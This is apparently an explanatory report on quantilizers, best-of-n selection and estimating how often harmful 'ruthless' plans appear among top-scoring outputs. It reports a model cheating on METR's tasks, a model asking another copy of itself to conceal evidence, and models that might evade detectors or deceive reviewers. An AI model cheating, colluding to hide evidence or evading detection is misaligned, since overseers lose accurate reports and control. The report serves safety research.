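METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how METR treats the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
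| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, so the longest estimate is far longer than any task the model attempted.

The difference between the estimates still shows that cheating makes up a large part of the apparent success on long tasks. METR calculates a time horizon from how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the model cheated only on short tasks that it usually solves anyway, counting those runs as successes would hardly change the estimate. For the estimate to grow more than twentyfold, many runs on long tasks must change from failure to success.

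Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly twice, passes by cheating five times and fails honestly three times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the cheating runs are left out. Of the seven runs that pass, five (71%) involve cheating, which is 1.4 times the 50% share among all ten runs.

We can't calculate this ratio for the real model from METR's estimates, because they don't show how often failed runs involved cheating. On several of the long tasks, though, METR had no data left after it removed the runs with cheating, so every run it had for those tasks must have involved cheating. Cheating was therefore as common among the successful runs as among all runs, which makes the ratio for those tasks exactly 1. A quantilizer drawing on such runs would still be certain to pick one with cheating, because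 every run in the base involves it. Concentration matters most when cheating is rare in the base.

A trained model is also a poor substitute for a human base. Developers train such models partly by rewarding answers that pass automatic checks, so the model's ordinary output has already gone through selection before any quantilizer ranks it. A human contractor who broke into a client's hidden tests would risk losing the client, so plans drawn from human contractors would presumably contain fewer such attempts. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat.

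A lower rate in a later model would not necessarily mean less cheating. METR warns that models might learn to evade detection, and in some incidents that OpenAI reported, a model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A firm that uses an automatic detector to measure what share of its plans are ruthless faces the same problem, because the plans that escape detection may be the most skilfully deceptive.

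### Differences between kinds of task

Ruthless plans seem most concentrated at the top in contests that have an exact score and a forbidden way to improve it. Sanctioned weightlifters lifted between 10% and 19% more on average than others in their body-weight category, and they were more common at each higher level of the ranking. Testing practice may exaggerate how concentrated they were at the top, but a large share of the dopers exposed by retests were medallists, which also suggests concentration there. The American survey suggests that differences within an already elite group may be much smaller.

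In persuasion, the measured concentration is weak and depends on the audience, except for misrepresentation and populist rhetoric, which rose with both audiences. These results come from selecting one message in two, so they don't measure the concentration among the best 1% of messages. In business and programming, ruthless or dishonest runs are common among successful runs, but no concentration ratio is available for either field.

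The firm's task, gaining market share, is similar to those in the business simulations. Evidence from other fields can't show whether the firm's ruthless plans are distributed like the sanctioned lifters or like the ruthless plans in the concentrated pool, so the firm needs to count the ruthless plans near the top of its own ranking before it sets q below the 10% that the bound requires.

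## Estimating the ruthless share of the top ranks from samples

The firm can estimate the ruthless share of its best-scoring plans by drawing plans from the base, ranking them and having reviewers read the ones at the top. For a tolerance of 1%, reading 300 plans can be enough. Stricter tolerances require far more reading, and the accuracy of the count depends on how well reviewers can recognize a ruthless plan.

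### Reading the top plans

To test q = 1%, the firm takes these steps:

1. It draws 30,000 plans from the base and ranks them by score.
2. It sets aside the top 300 and records the score of the 301st plan as the cut.
3. Reviewers read the 300 plans and mark the ruthless ones.
4. The firm divides the number of ruthless plans by 300 to estimate d(1%), and calculates an upper confidence limit.
5. It repeats the test at other values of q.

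The share of the base above the recorded cutoff won't be exactly 1%, but it will usually be between 0.9% and 1.1%. If the quantilizer later uses the same cutoff, the estimate applies to exactly the plans it picks from.

The 95% upper confidence limit, which allows for luck in sampling, is the ruthless share at which reviewers would find so few ruthless plans only 5% of the time. In the concentrated pool, six of the top 100 plans are ruthless, so the estimate is 6% and the upper limit is 11.5%. If the true share were 1%, six or more would turn up in only about one pool in 2,000. The firm can therefore reject q = 1% after 100 readings, but approving a quantile takes more readings.

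### How many plans an approval takes

Suppose reviewers read n top plans and find no ruthless ones. If the true share is d, the chance of this is (1 − d)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for d gives an upper limit of about 3/n. To show that d(q) is at most ε, the firm therefore needs about

- 3/ε plans from the top q,
- 3/(ε × q) plans from the base.

For ε = 1% and q = 1%, that is 300 top plans and 30,000 base plans. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version of this limit, which splits the 5% between errors in both directions and would require about 370 top plans. The firm only needs to know that the share isn't too high, so the one-sided limit is enough.

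| Tolerance, ε | Top plans to read | Base plans for q = 10% | Base plans for q = 1% | Base plans for q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 million | 30 million |

A firm that wants at most a 1% chance of a ruthless plan over 100 choices needs the sample in the last row of the table. At ten minutes per plan, reading 300 plans takes 50 hours and reading 30,000 takes 5,000 hours, nearly three years of full-time work for one person. A language model could supply 3 million plans, but the firm could hardly collect that many from people.

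A smaller q requires drawing more plans but not reading more of them, so reading the top-ranked plans takes much less work than estimating p. To approve q = 1% from the bound p/q, the firm would have to show that p is at most 0.01%, which would require its reviewers to read 30,000 random plans without finding a ruthless one.

A safe quantile will often fail the test. If the true share is 0.5%, half the tolerance, the top 300 plans contain no ruthless ones only 22% of the time. After finding one ruthless plan, the firm needs about 470 readings in total to get the limit down to 1%, and after finding two it needs about 630. At q = 10%, the concentrated pool has a share of 0.9%, which is within tolerance, but a firm sampling from a base with that share would need about 27,000 readings to have an even chance of showing that the share is within tolerance.

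The firm should fix the number of readings in advance. Nazeri and colleagues show that the confidence limits jump whenever a harmful output appears, so a firm that keeps reading until the limit happens to fall below 1% will approve too many quantiles. Testing many values of q and taking the smallest that passes has the same effect. The firm can avoid this by starting at q = 10%, moving to a smaller q only after a success, and stopping at the first failure, which keeps the chance of approving any unsafe quantile at 5%.

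### Extrapolating to a quantile too small to sample

When the firm can't draw enough plans to test a small q, it can measure d(q) at larger q and extend the trend. On a graph of log d against log q, the earlier exponent formula is a straight line with slope −a. Suppose the ruthless share is 0.3% in the top 10% and 0.9% in the top 1%. The share triples when q falls tenfold, so extending the line gives 2.7% for the top 0.1%.

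Sampling error alone makes this prediction rough. If reviewers read 3,000 plans at each of the two settings and found 9 ruthless plans at the first and 27 at the second, the 95% range for the prediction would be about 1% to 7%.

The true curve may also bend in either direction. In the earlier model with equal spreads and a shift of 2, each point of score multiplies the odds of ruthlessness by the same factor, but each tenfold reduction in q raises the score threshold by less than the one before. The threshold rises by 1.04 points from the top 10% to the top 1%, then by 0.76 points from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. The ruthless share therefore grows more slowly than the line predicts.

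Now suppose that ordinary ruthless plans, such as blackmail, make up 0.1% of plans at every rank. Another one plan in 100,000 seizes control of the payment network, and these plans outscore all others. They barely raise the ruthless share of the top 10%, but they make up about 1% of the top 0.1%.

| Ranking | d(q) for the top 10% | d(q) for the top 1% | Line's prediction for the top 0.1% | True d(q) for the top 0.1% |
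|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthless plans score 2 standard deviations higher | 0.76% | 3.7% | 18% | 13% |
| Some ruthless plans appear only at the very top | 0.11% | 0.2% | 0.36% | 1.1% |

In the second case, a firm with a tolerance of 1% would wrongly approve q = 0.1%. At q = 0.01%, the line predicts a ruthless share of 0.66%, but the true share is about 10%. The firm would probably get no warning from its sample, because 30,000 draws have a 74% chance of containing none of the plans that seize control.

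Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested a similar extrapolation on language models. For each of 100 to 1,000 test queries, they measured the probability that a model would give a particular harmful answer. They plotted the ten highest results on a scale where extreme values should lie roughly on a line, fitted a line through them, and used it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

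The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and even then there is no guarantee that any single forecast is accurate. Accuracy within a factor of ten is also too coarse for the firm, because a prediction of 2.7% could then mean a true value anywhere from 0.27% to 27%. The firm can use extrapolation to rule out a quantile that looks far too risky, but it shouldn't use it to approve one.

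Extrapolation has also done worse than search in small language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods that search for inputs leading to a rare output with methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate from it. The search methods gave better estimates, although both kinds beat plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains a weakness of one extrapolation method, which splits the internal values into two components and recombines them as if they were independent, when they may only be uncorrelated.

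### Making rare plans appear more often

A plan drawn from the base is both ruthless and above the cut with probability d(q) × q. If d(q) equals the firm's tolerance of 1% and q = 1%, this happens in one draw in 10,000 on average. Methods for estimating the probability of rare language model outputs can reduce the number of draws needed.

In importance sampling, researchers draw from a second model that produces the rare output more often and then correct for the difference. If the second model is 50 times as likely to write a certain blackmail plan, each appearance of that plan counts as one fiftieth. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create the second model by adjusting the original's internal values to make harmful answers more likely. They matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer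 samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

The method requires access to the model's weights. Its estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions. A single estimate can still be much too low if the second model rarely writes some kind of ruthless plan that the original writes. For example, a firm that steers its model towards blackmail might learn little about sabotage.

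*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second model. The method pauses the original model at several points while it writes, groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to become harmful, and copies or drops answers so that the groups that seem more likely to become harmful get more continuations. Each copy carries a share of its group's probability, so the total stays correct. The estimate is unbiased however the researchers form the groups, though poor groups make it noisier. The firm could reuse the same samples if its board later changed the definition of a ruthless plan.

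Firms that can only query a model have fewer options. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages. Each stage keeps the prompts that produce the most extreme responses and generates variations that are at least as extreme. Multiplying the fractions kept at each stage gives the overall probability, in some cases after only 200 evaluations. The firm could work up its ranking in the same way, from the top 10% to the top 1% and then the top 0.1%. But variations on the same few plans aren't independent, so the 3/n rule would overstate how much the firm had learned.

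Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of excessively long or repetitive responses to artificially generated prompts. They caution that these probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in actual use. To estimate its own risk, the firm would have to start from its real base distribution.

Nazeri and colleagues compute a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They search the possible answers and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones they find. The true probability can't be lower than this sum but can be far higher, so the method can prove that a quantile is unsafe but not that it is safe. In one experiment with Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, the highest lower bound was about six in ten million, while plain sampling with a similar budget could only place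 the probability between zero and about 5%.

The firm may care more about how long it can use the system before something goes wrong. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) predicts a lower bound on how many responses a model will give to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. If each choice independently has a 1% chance of being a ruthless plan, the first ten are all legitimate about 90% of the time, so 11 would be a valid lower bound at the 90% level.

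To set such bounds for new prompts, Davidov and colleagues train a model to predict the number, then correct its predictions using separate data. With high probability, the corrected bounds hold for close to the chosen share of prompts, such as 90%, even if the model predicts poorly. They tested the method on about 99,000 sentence openings from a collection used to study toxic language, and the bounds held at close to the intended rate.

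This guarantee requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the old ones, though successive responses to one prompt may depend on each other. It also holds only on average over all prompts. A firm that selected the tasks with the highest predicted bounds couldn't assume that 90% of those bounds were correct. The same problem arises when a quantilizer selects the highest-scoring plans.

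### Ruthless plans that reviewers miss

All of these methods count only the plans that reviewers, or an automatic judge, recognize as ruthless. If reviewers miss a fraction m of the ruthless plans, the true share is the observed share divided by 1 − m. For example, if they mark 0.6% of the top plans as ruthless but miss 40% of the ruthless ones, the true share is 1%. The required sample size grows by the same factor, so reviewers who miss half of the ruthless plans have to read 600 top plans instead of 300 and find no ruthless ones.

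The firm can't safely measure m on the whole pool and apply it to the top. Some plans reach the top because they deceive people well, and the same skill may deceive reviewers. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of the ruthless plans in the whole pool but 60% of those in the top 1%, and they mark 0.5% of the top plans as ruthless. Dividing by 0.8 gives an estimate of 0.63%, which is within the tolerance, but the true share is 0.5% divided by 0.4, or 1.25%.

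Extrapolation makes this error worse. The earlier line used true ruthless shares of 0.3% in the top 10% and 0.9% in the top 1%. If reviewers miss 20% of the ruthless plans in the first group and 60% in the second, they will observe shares of 0.24% and 0.36%. A line fitted to these observed shares predicts 0.54% for the top 0.1%, a fifth of the 2.7% predicted from the true shares.

To estimate m near the top, the firm can plant known ruthless plans among the best-scoring ones and see how many the reviewers catch. It can also have two teams read the same plans separately. Suppose one team finds 12 ruthless plans, the other finds ten, and eight are on both lists. The second team then caught two thirds of the plans the first team found. If it catches two thirds of all ruthless plans, there are 15 in total, so both teams missed one. Planting underestimates m if some ruthless plans are more deceptive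 than the planted ones, and using two teams underestimates it if some fool both teams.

False alarms are easier to correct, because reviewers can reread the few marked plans. An automatic judge makes large samples practical but adds errors. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection. In some of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, the judge only checks whether an answer contains a word from a short list. Their proof covers the judge's labels, whether or not those labels match real harm.

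### When a model imitates people badly

If the firm counts ruthless plans written by people but its quantilizer draws from a language model, the human and model distributions may differ most on rare ruthless plans. A training set of 10,000 human plans contains many price cuts but perhaps only one plan to sabotage a payment network. One example is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. A kind of plan that people propose once in 100,000 times probably won't appear in the training set, so the model's estimate of its frequency has to come from other plans.

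Tests of overall accuracy would hardly detect such errors. A model that proposes ruthless plans 0.2% of the time instead of 0.1% misplaces only 0.1% of the total probability. But if the extra ruthless plans all rank in the top 1%, they add about ten percentage points to d(1%).

As with p, reviewers have to check the model's own plans, drawn with the same settings that the quantilizer will use. Even the temperature, which controls how varied a model's output is, can change how many ruthless plans they find. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, one model gave no harmful answers to a prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

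The wording of a request can also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues found this when they had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models they were testing. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the probability of a harmful answer rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 under the wording most likely to produce one. If managers will phrase their requests in many different ways, the firm should draw its test plans from a similar mix of requests and repeat the count when that mix changes.

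## Working out how much capability a safe quantile gives up

Once the firm has estimated its smallest safe quantile, q*, it needs to know how good the plans in that quantile are. If scores follow a normal distribution, moving from the top 1% to the top 10% reduces the chosen plans' average lead over the base by only about a third. Whether the firm can accept that loss depends on the score its task requires.

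### The average score of the top plans

A quantilizer picks at random from the top q, so its expected score is the average score of those plans. If scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and z is the score at the cut, this average is

φ(z)/q,

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. At q = 10%, the cut is at 1.28 and the height there is about 0.175, so the average is 1.75.

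The firm's forecasts in the earlier example averaged 1 percentage point of market share over the whole pool, 3 points in the top 10% and 4 points in the top 1%. The last column of the table uses a normal distribution with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 1.14 points, which fits these figures.

| Quantile, q | Average score, in standard deviations | Best-of-n with n = 1/q | Average forecast gain |
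|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1.0 points |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.54 | 3.0 points |
| 1% | 2.67 | 2.51 | 4.0 points |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 3.24 | 4.8 points |

The first tenfold cut in q raises the score by 1.75 standard deviations, the second by 0.91 and the third by 0.70. Each cut also multiplies the limit on expected harm by ten, so the firm accepts a larger increase in risk each time for a smaller gain in score.

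The loss in average gain is different for other distributions. If plans that gain ten times as much are a hundred times rarer, the average gain of the top q is proportional to 1/√q, so raising q from 1% to 10% cuts it by a factor of 3.2. If gains are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the same change lowers the average only from 99.5 to 95.

### What each ranking leaves the firm

The table applies the formula to the values of q* found earlier for a tolerance of 1%.

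| Ranking of the ruthless plans | q* | Average score, in standard deviations | Average forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 1 | 0.77% | 2.76 | 4.1 points |
| Same average, twice the spread | 1.3% | 2.6 | 3.9 points |
| Shift of 2 | 7.0% | 1.92 | 3.2 points |
| Concentrated pool | 9% | 1.80 | 3.1 points |
| Shift of 3 | 9.5% | 1.78 | 3.0 points |
| Unknown (bound p/q) | 10% | 1.75 | 3.0 points |

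When the shift rises from 1 to 3, the firm's gain falls by about one standard deviation, or 1.1 points of market share. But at a shift of 3, the firm still gains three times as much as it would by imitating people.

The table also shows that the value of measuring the ranking depends on how concentrated the pool is. If the pool is concentrated, learning every rank lets the firm lower q from 10% to 9%, which adds about 0.06 points and hardly justifies weeks of reading. If the shift is only 1, the same work adds 1.1 points.

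Repeated use can reduce the gain more than concentration does. With five choices, the bound requires q = 50%, where the average forecast gain is 1.9 points. With ten choices, the firm can only imitate human planners, and the gain is 1 point.

### Selection measured in bits

Each halving of q adds one *bit* of selection, so a quantilizer applies log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits at q = 10%, 6.6 at 1% and 10 at 0.1%. A tenfold rise in q* therefore reduces the selection the quantilizer can safely apply by 3.3 bits. The firm can safely apply 7.0 bits if the shift is 1, and 3.4 if it is 3.

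The same number measures how far the quantilizer's choices move from the base distribution, a distance called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n, this distance is at most log n − (n − 1)/n in natural units. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses this bound to compare ways of optimizing language models. The bound is 2.0 bits for ten draws and 5.2 for a hundred, so best-of-n stays somewhat closer to the base than a quantilizer with q = 1/n and scores somewhat lower.

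Wahi argues that distance from the base cannot rank methods by danger, because a method may move far in a direction where the score is accurate, or move slightly and land on an error. In the firm's pool, a quantilizer at q = 1% applies 6.6 bits of selection whether the ruthless plans are evenly spread or concentrated among the best plans, but it is 60 times as likely to pick one when they are concentrated. The size of the scoring error is also a poor guide to danger. A forecast that overstates every plan by 2 points still ranks the plans correctly, so harder selection does no damage.

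One argument against quantilizers is that they are merely optimizers with a limit on the length of their output. It has two halves:

- Take the best strategy that an optimizer can describe in n bits. If the base favours short descriptions, it gives this strategy a probability of about 2^(−n), give or take a constant factor. A quantilizer with q no larger than that probability picks only strategies that score at least as well.
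- Now list random draws from the base, using a fixed pseudorandom generator. One of the first 2^n or so draws probably lies in the top 2^(−n) of the base. Writing down its position takes about n bits, so an optimizer with n bits plus a constant can name a strategy from the quantilizer's top group.

If limiting an AI system's output is not enough to make it safe, the argument concludes, quantilization is not enough either.

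The equivalence applies to scores, not to the chance of harm when the base consists of human plans. "Bomb the rival's warehouse" is four words long, so an optimizer with a short output could choose it every time. If only one human plan in a million proposes it, a quantilizer with q = 10% picks it with probability at most 1 in 100,000.

The constant also matters. Ten extra bits add little to the length of a computer program, but they correspond to a factor of about 1,000 in q, the difference between imitating humans and sampling from the top 0.1% of their plans.

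### The range of quantiles that are both safe and useful

A quantile is *usable* if it is at least q* and small enough that the average score meets the task's requirement. For example, the firm might need a certain average gain to justify the system's cost.

| Required average gain | Largest useful q | Usable range, shift of 1 | Usable range, concentrated pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 45% | 0.77% to 45% | 9% to 45% |
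| 3 points | 10% | 0.77% to 10% | 9% to 10% |
| 3.5 points | 3.6% | 0.77% to 3.6% | none |
| 4 points | 1.1% | 0.77% to 1.1% | none |
| 4.5 points | 0.3% | none | none |

The range is empty whenever the required score exceeds the average score of the top q*. For the concentrated pool, this happens just above 3 points.

A quantilizer gives poor results when q is above or below the usable range. If q is too large, it admits so many mediocre plans that the average is mediocre too, and if q is too small, it excludes the good harmless plans and leaves mostly harmful ones. An operator who sees poor results has to find out which has happened, because the first problem calls for a smaller q and the second for a larger one.

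In tasks where only harmful plans score well, every quantile with a high average score is dangerous, and the firm needs a different way to score plans.

One suggested alternative is to choose at random among plans that score within some percentage of the best. This avoids mediocre plans but makes the second failure more likely. In a pool of 10,000, the best forecast would be about 5.4 points, and only about four plans would come within 10% of it. In the concentrated pool, the plans at ranks 1 and 4 are ruthless, so the system would pick a ruthless plan about half the time.

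The firm may also care more about reaching a target than about the average. About 4% of its plans have a forecast gain of at least 3 points. At q = 9%, the quantilizer picks one of them only 44% of the time, although the average forecast is slightly above 3 points. If the firm has to reach 3 points with near certainty, q must be about 4%, and the concentrated pool has no usable range of q.

### Whether more capability always means more danger

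For a fixed base and score, a smaller q raises the expected score and weakens the limit on harm. A common objection is the stronger claim that, because q controls both, a quantilizer becomes more dangerous exactly as much as it becomes more capable.

The first few bits of selection add far more capability than later ones for the same proportional increase in the limit on harm. Going from imitation to q = 50% adds 0.80 standard deviations and doubles the limit. Going from 1% to 0.1% adds less than that and multiplies the limit by ten.

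The actual risk may not change in step with the guarantee. When the firm moves from q = 10% to 1%, its average forecast rises by a third in either pool, but the chance of a ruthless plan rises only in the concentrated one. If exposure usually ruins ruthless plans and the score includes that loss, lowering q can reduce the risk. So the objection is strongest for an operator who knows only the overall share of ruthless plans, and weaker for one who has measured their share in the top ranks.

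### The quantile with the highest guaranteed value

If the firm has no required score, it can choose the q that maximizes the guaranteed value from the earlier trade-off, which is the average score of the top q minus k/q. Here η is k, the average hidden cost of a plan in the base.

Write s(u) for the score at rank u. The average score is the integral of s(u) from 0 to q, divided by q, so the guaranteed value is

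(∫₀^q s(u) du − k)/q.

Increasing q slightly adds plans with score s(q). This raises the guaranteed value if s(q) is above it and lowers it if s(q) is below. The firm should therefore stop increasing q when s(q) equals the guaranteed value. Because scores only fall as q increases, the guaranteed value has just one peak.

For normal scores, the condition becomes φ(z) − zq = k, and the guaranteed value at the best quantile is simply z.

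| Average hidden cost, k | Best q | Average score | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 3.02 | 2.72 |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 2.32 | 1.94 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 1.45 | 0.90 |

All figures except q are in standard deviations of the score. A hundredfold increase in the hidden cost raises the best q about 56-fold and cuts the guaranteed value by two thirds.

The firm earlier compared only three settings at an average overstatement of 0.1 points and chose q = 10%, which guarantees 2 points. The optimum is about 17%, which guarantees 2.1 points. The curve is flat near its peak, so the firm loses little by missing it slightly.

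This method can conflict with a fixed tolerance for ruthless choices. If all the hidden cost comes from ruthless plans, which make up 0.1% of the base, then k is 0.1% of the cost of one ruthless plan. If that cost is ten standard deviations, k is 0.01 and the best q is 2.6%, at which up to 3.8% of choices could be ruthless. For the best q to be 10%, which lowers that limit to 1%, a ruthless plan would have to cost as much as 54 points of market share. A board that insists on a 1% tolerance is acting as if forged laboratory results or blackmail cost at least about that much.

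### A square-root rule for bounded rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* derives a similar optimum for an agent that can stay in any state it likes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, high rewards are common, and at most a fraction c of the states are corrupt, meaning that they show a false reward. The agent visits every state and then picks at random among those whose observed reward is above a threshold. The best guarantee comes from a threshold of

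1 − √c.

If rewards are evenly spread, this means picking from the top √c of the states. With c = 0.1%, the threshold is 0.968, the agent picks from the top 3.2%, and its average reward is at most about 0.06 below the best possible.

In the worst case, 3.2% of its choices are corrupt, more than three times the firm's tolerance. The theorem allows this because it counts a corrupt state as worth nothing, whereas a ruthless plan can do great damage. The proof also counts each good state as worth only the threshold reward. If we use the average reward of the top group instead, our formula gives a best q of √(2c), or 4.5%.

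The paper also tests the idea in a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square shows a reward of 1 but is worth nothing, between one and four goal squares are worth 0.9, and the empty squares are worth 0.1. The comparison includes Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action and mostly takes the best one. It also includes a softmax version, which takes actions with higher estimated values more often. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs.

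| Goal squares | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, range over three thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.11 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

With two or four goal squares, the quantilizers earned about as much observed reward as Q-learning and much more true reward. Individual runs varied widely because an agent that happened to pick the corrupt square stayed there.

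The experiment provides little evidence about how to choose the threshold. The three thresholds tested, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, all admit the same squares, because no square has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9. When there was one goal square, results differed greatly between thresholds, presumably because of how the agents learned or moved.

For the boat race, the paper estimates that a quantilizer would have to give up about 20% of the observed reward. Driving in circles scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so a slightly lower threshold would admit many honest ways to win.

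### Quantilizers trained on human play

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on video pinball and two other control tasks. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line quickly, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. The agents saw only a flawed score. In Mountain Car it was how far right the car was, and in Hopper it was how far the robot leaned forward at the ankle.

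The agents trained to maximize these scores failed at the real tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned forward until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than these agents on all three tasks.

The results were much weaker against plain imitation. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 1% clearly beat imitation, and larger values of q made little difference in Hopper. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and video pinball. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks is therefore too broad.

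Hopper had the advantage that its best-scoring demonstrations were also better at the real task, so selecting by the flawed score picked better examples. It also had 3,835 recorded runs, so the top 1% contained about 38, while the top 1% of video pinball's 380 games contained about four, which is very little for a neural network to learn from. Carey's theory gave a guarantee only for video pinball, but the score there showed no clear trend as q fell. In practice, a small q reduces capability by leaving the system fewer examples to learn from, an effect the formula φ(z)/q does not include.

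### The point where more selection lowers true quality

Experiments with language models mostly use best-of-n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the number of draws beyond which true quality falls the *hacking threshold*. A simple case shows how low it can be. Suppose a plan's true value equals its percentile, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% are worthless. The expected value of best-of-n is then

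n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1).

The expected value of the highest-scoring plan drawn is 0.45 with one draw, 0.62 with four and 0.07 with 50. Four draws are best when the top 5% of plans are worthless, even though the score ranks the other 95% correctly. If only the top 0.1% were worthless, the best number of draws would be about 31, close to the 1/√c that the square-root rule suggests, where c is the worthless fraction.

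Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four ways the true reward can change as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state that these are the only possible patterns for best-of-n when the true reward is bounded and never negative.

That claim is too general. Suppose the good plans are those between the median and the top 10%, plus the top 0.1%, and all others are worthless. The chance that the highest-ranked draw is a good plan is 40% with one draw, rises to 61% with three, falls to 5% with 50 and rises again to 63% with 1,000.

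*Whether or Where?* (2026) proves a single peak under the narrower condition that quality rises up to some rank and falls after it. In that case, once one more draw stops helping, no further draw helps, so an operator can increase n step by step and stop at the first decline. Averaging over different tasks may break the condition. If easy tasks peak early and hard tasks peak late, the combined curve can have several turning points, and the firm should tune n separately for each kind of task.

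In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and altered the scores so that, within the top few per cent, a higher score meant lower true quality. They compared best-of-n with soft best-of-n, which also draws n responses but picks among them at random, favouring higher scores. When the top 5% of scores were misleading, soft best-of-n at its best setting achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

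They also trained small reward models on preferences between responses, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell as n grew. In others, the learned score conflicted with true quality from the start, so it was best not to select. Their method for finding the best setting needs a sample of true rewards, such as ratings from a more expensive judge, so a firm cannot tune selection from its forecasts alone.

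The tails of the score distributions are part of the explanation, as they are for ruthless plans. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. If scores are normally distributed, wrong answers can win when their scores vary widely. Suppose half of all answers are correct, with scores that have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. About 63% of the top-scoring 55% of answers are then correct, but only 25% of the top 4.5% are. The paper also proposes a warning sign that uses only scores, but leaves open whether it works when wrong answers score higher on average, which is the case the firm has most reason to fear.

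*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calculates how much a flawed judge increases a model's error rate. The model initially answers 3.1% of a set of questions wrongly, and the judge overrates some of the wrong answers. Shifting the model's probabilities towards answers the judge prefers raises the error rate to 37.7%, about a twelvefold increase. A quantilizer with q = 10% could not have raised it above 31%, because it can multiply the share of wrong answers by at most ten.

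### Best-of-n in robots with a flawed simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the firm's problem because it measured safety and task success separately. It used a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a second simulator, the verifier, predicted the result of each one. The robot carried out the sequence with the best combined score for safety and progress.

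The researchers ran each of 60 tasks ten times, including tasks such as handing over a can without touching a person's hand. They also added errors to the verifier, either by shifting the predicted positions of objects with noise of about 10 centimetres or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

| Selection | Task completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
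| One proposal | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, flawed verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, selection still helped when the verifier was flawed. It achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations, so errors in the score hurt safety more than capability. Even with the accurate verifier, nearly all of the gain in safe completion came from the first five proposals.

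Safe completion fell on some tasks as the number of proposals grew. With noisy positions, safe completion of the can handover fell from 50% with five proposals to 10% with 75. In the hardest tasks near people, when the arm responded too strongly in the verifier, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and the can handover results come from ten runs per setting. The decline in the tasks near people appeared again when they increased the number of runs per task to 18.

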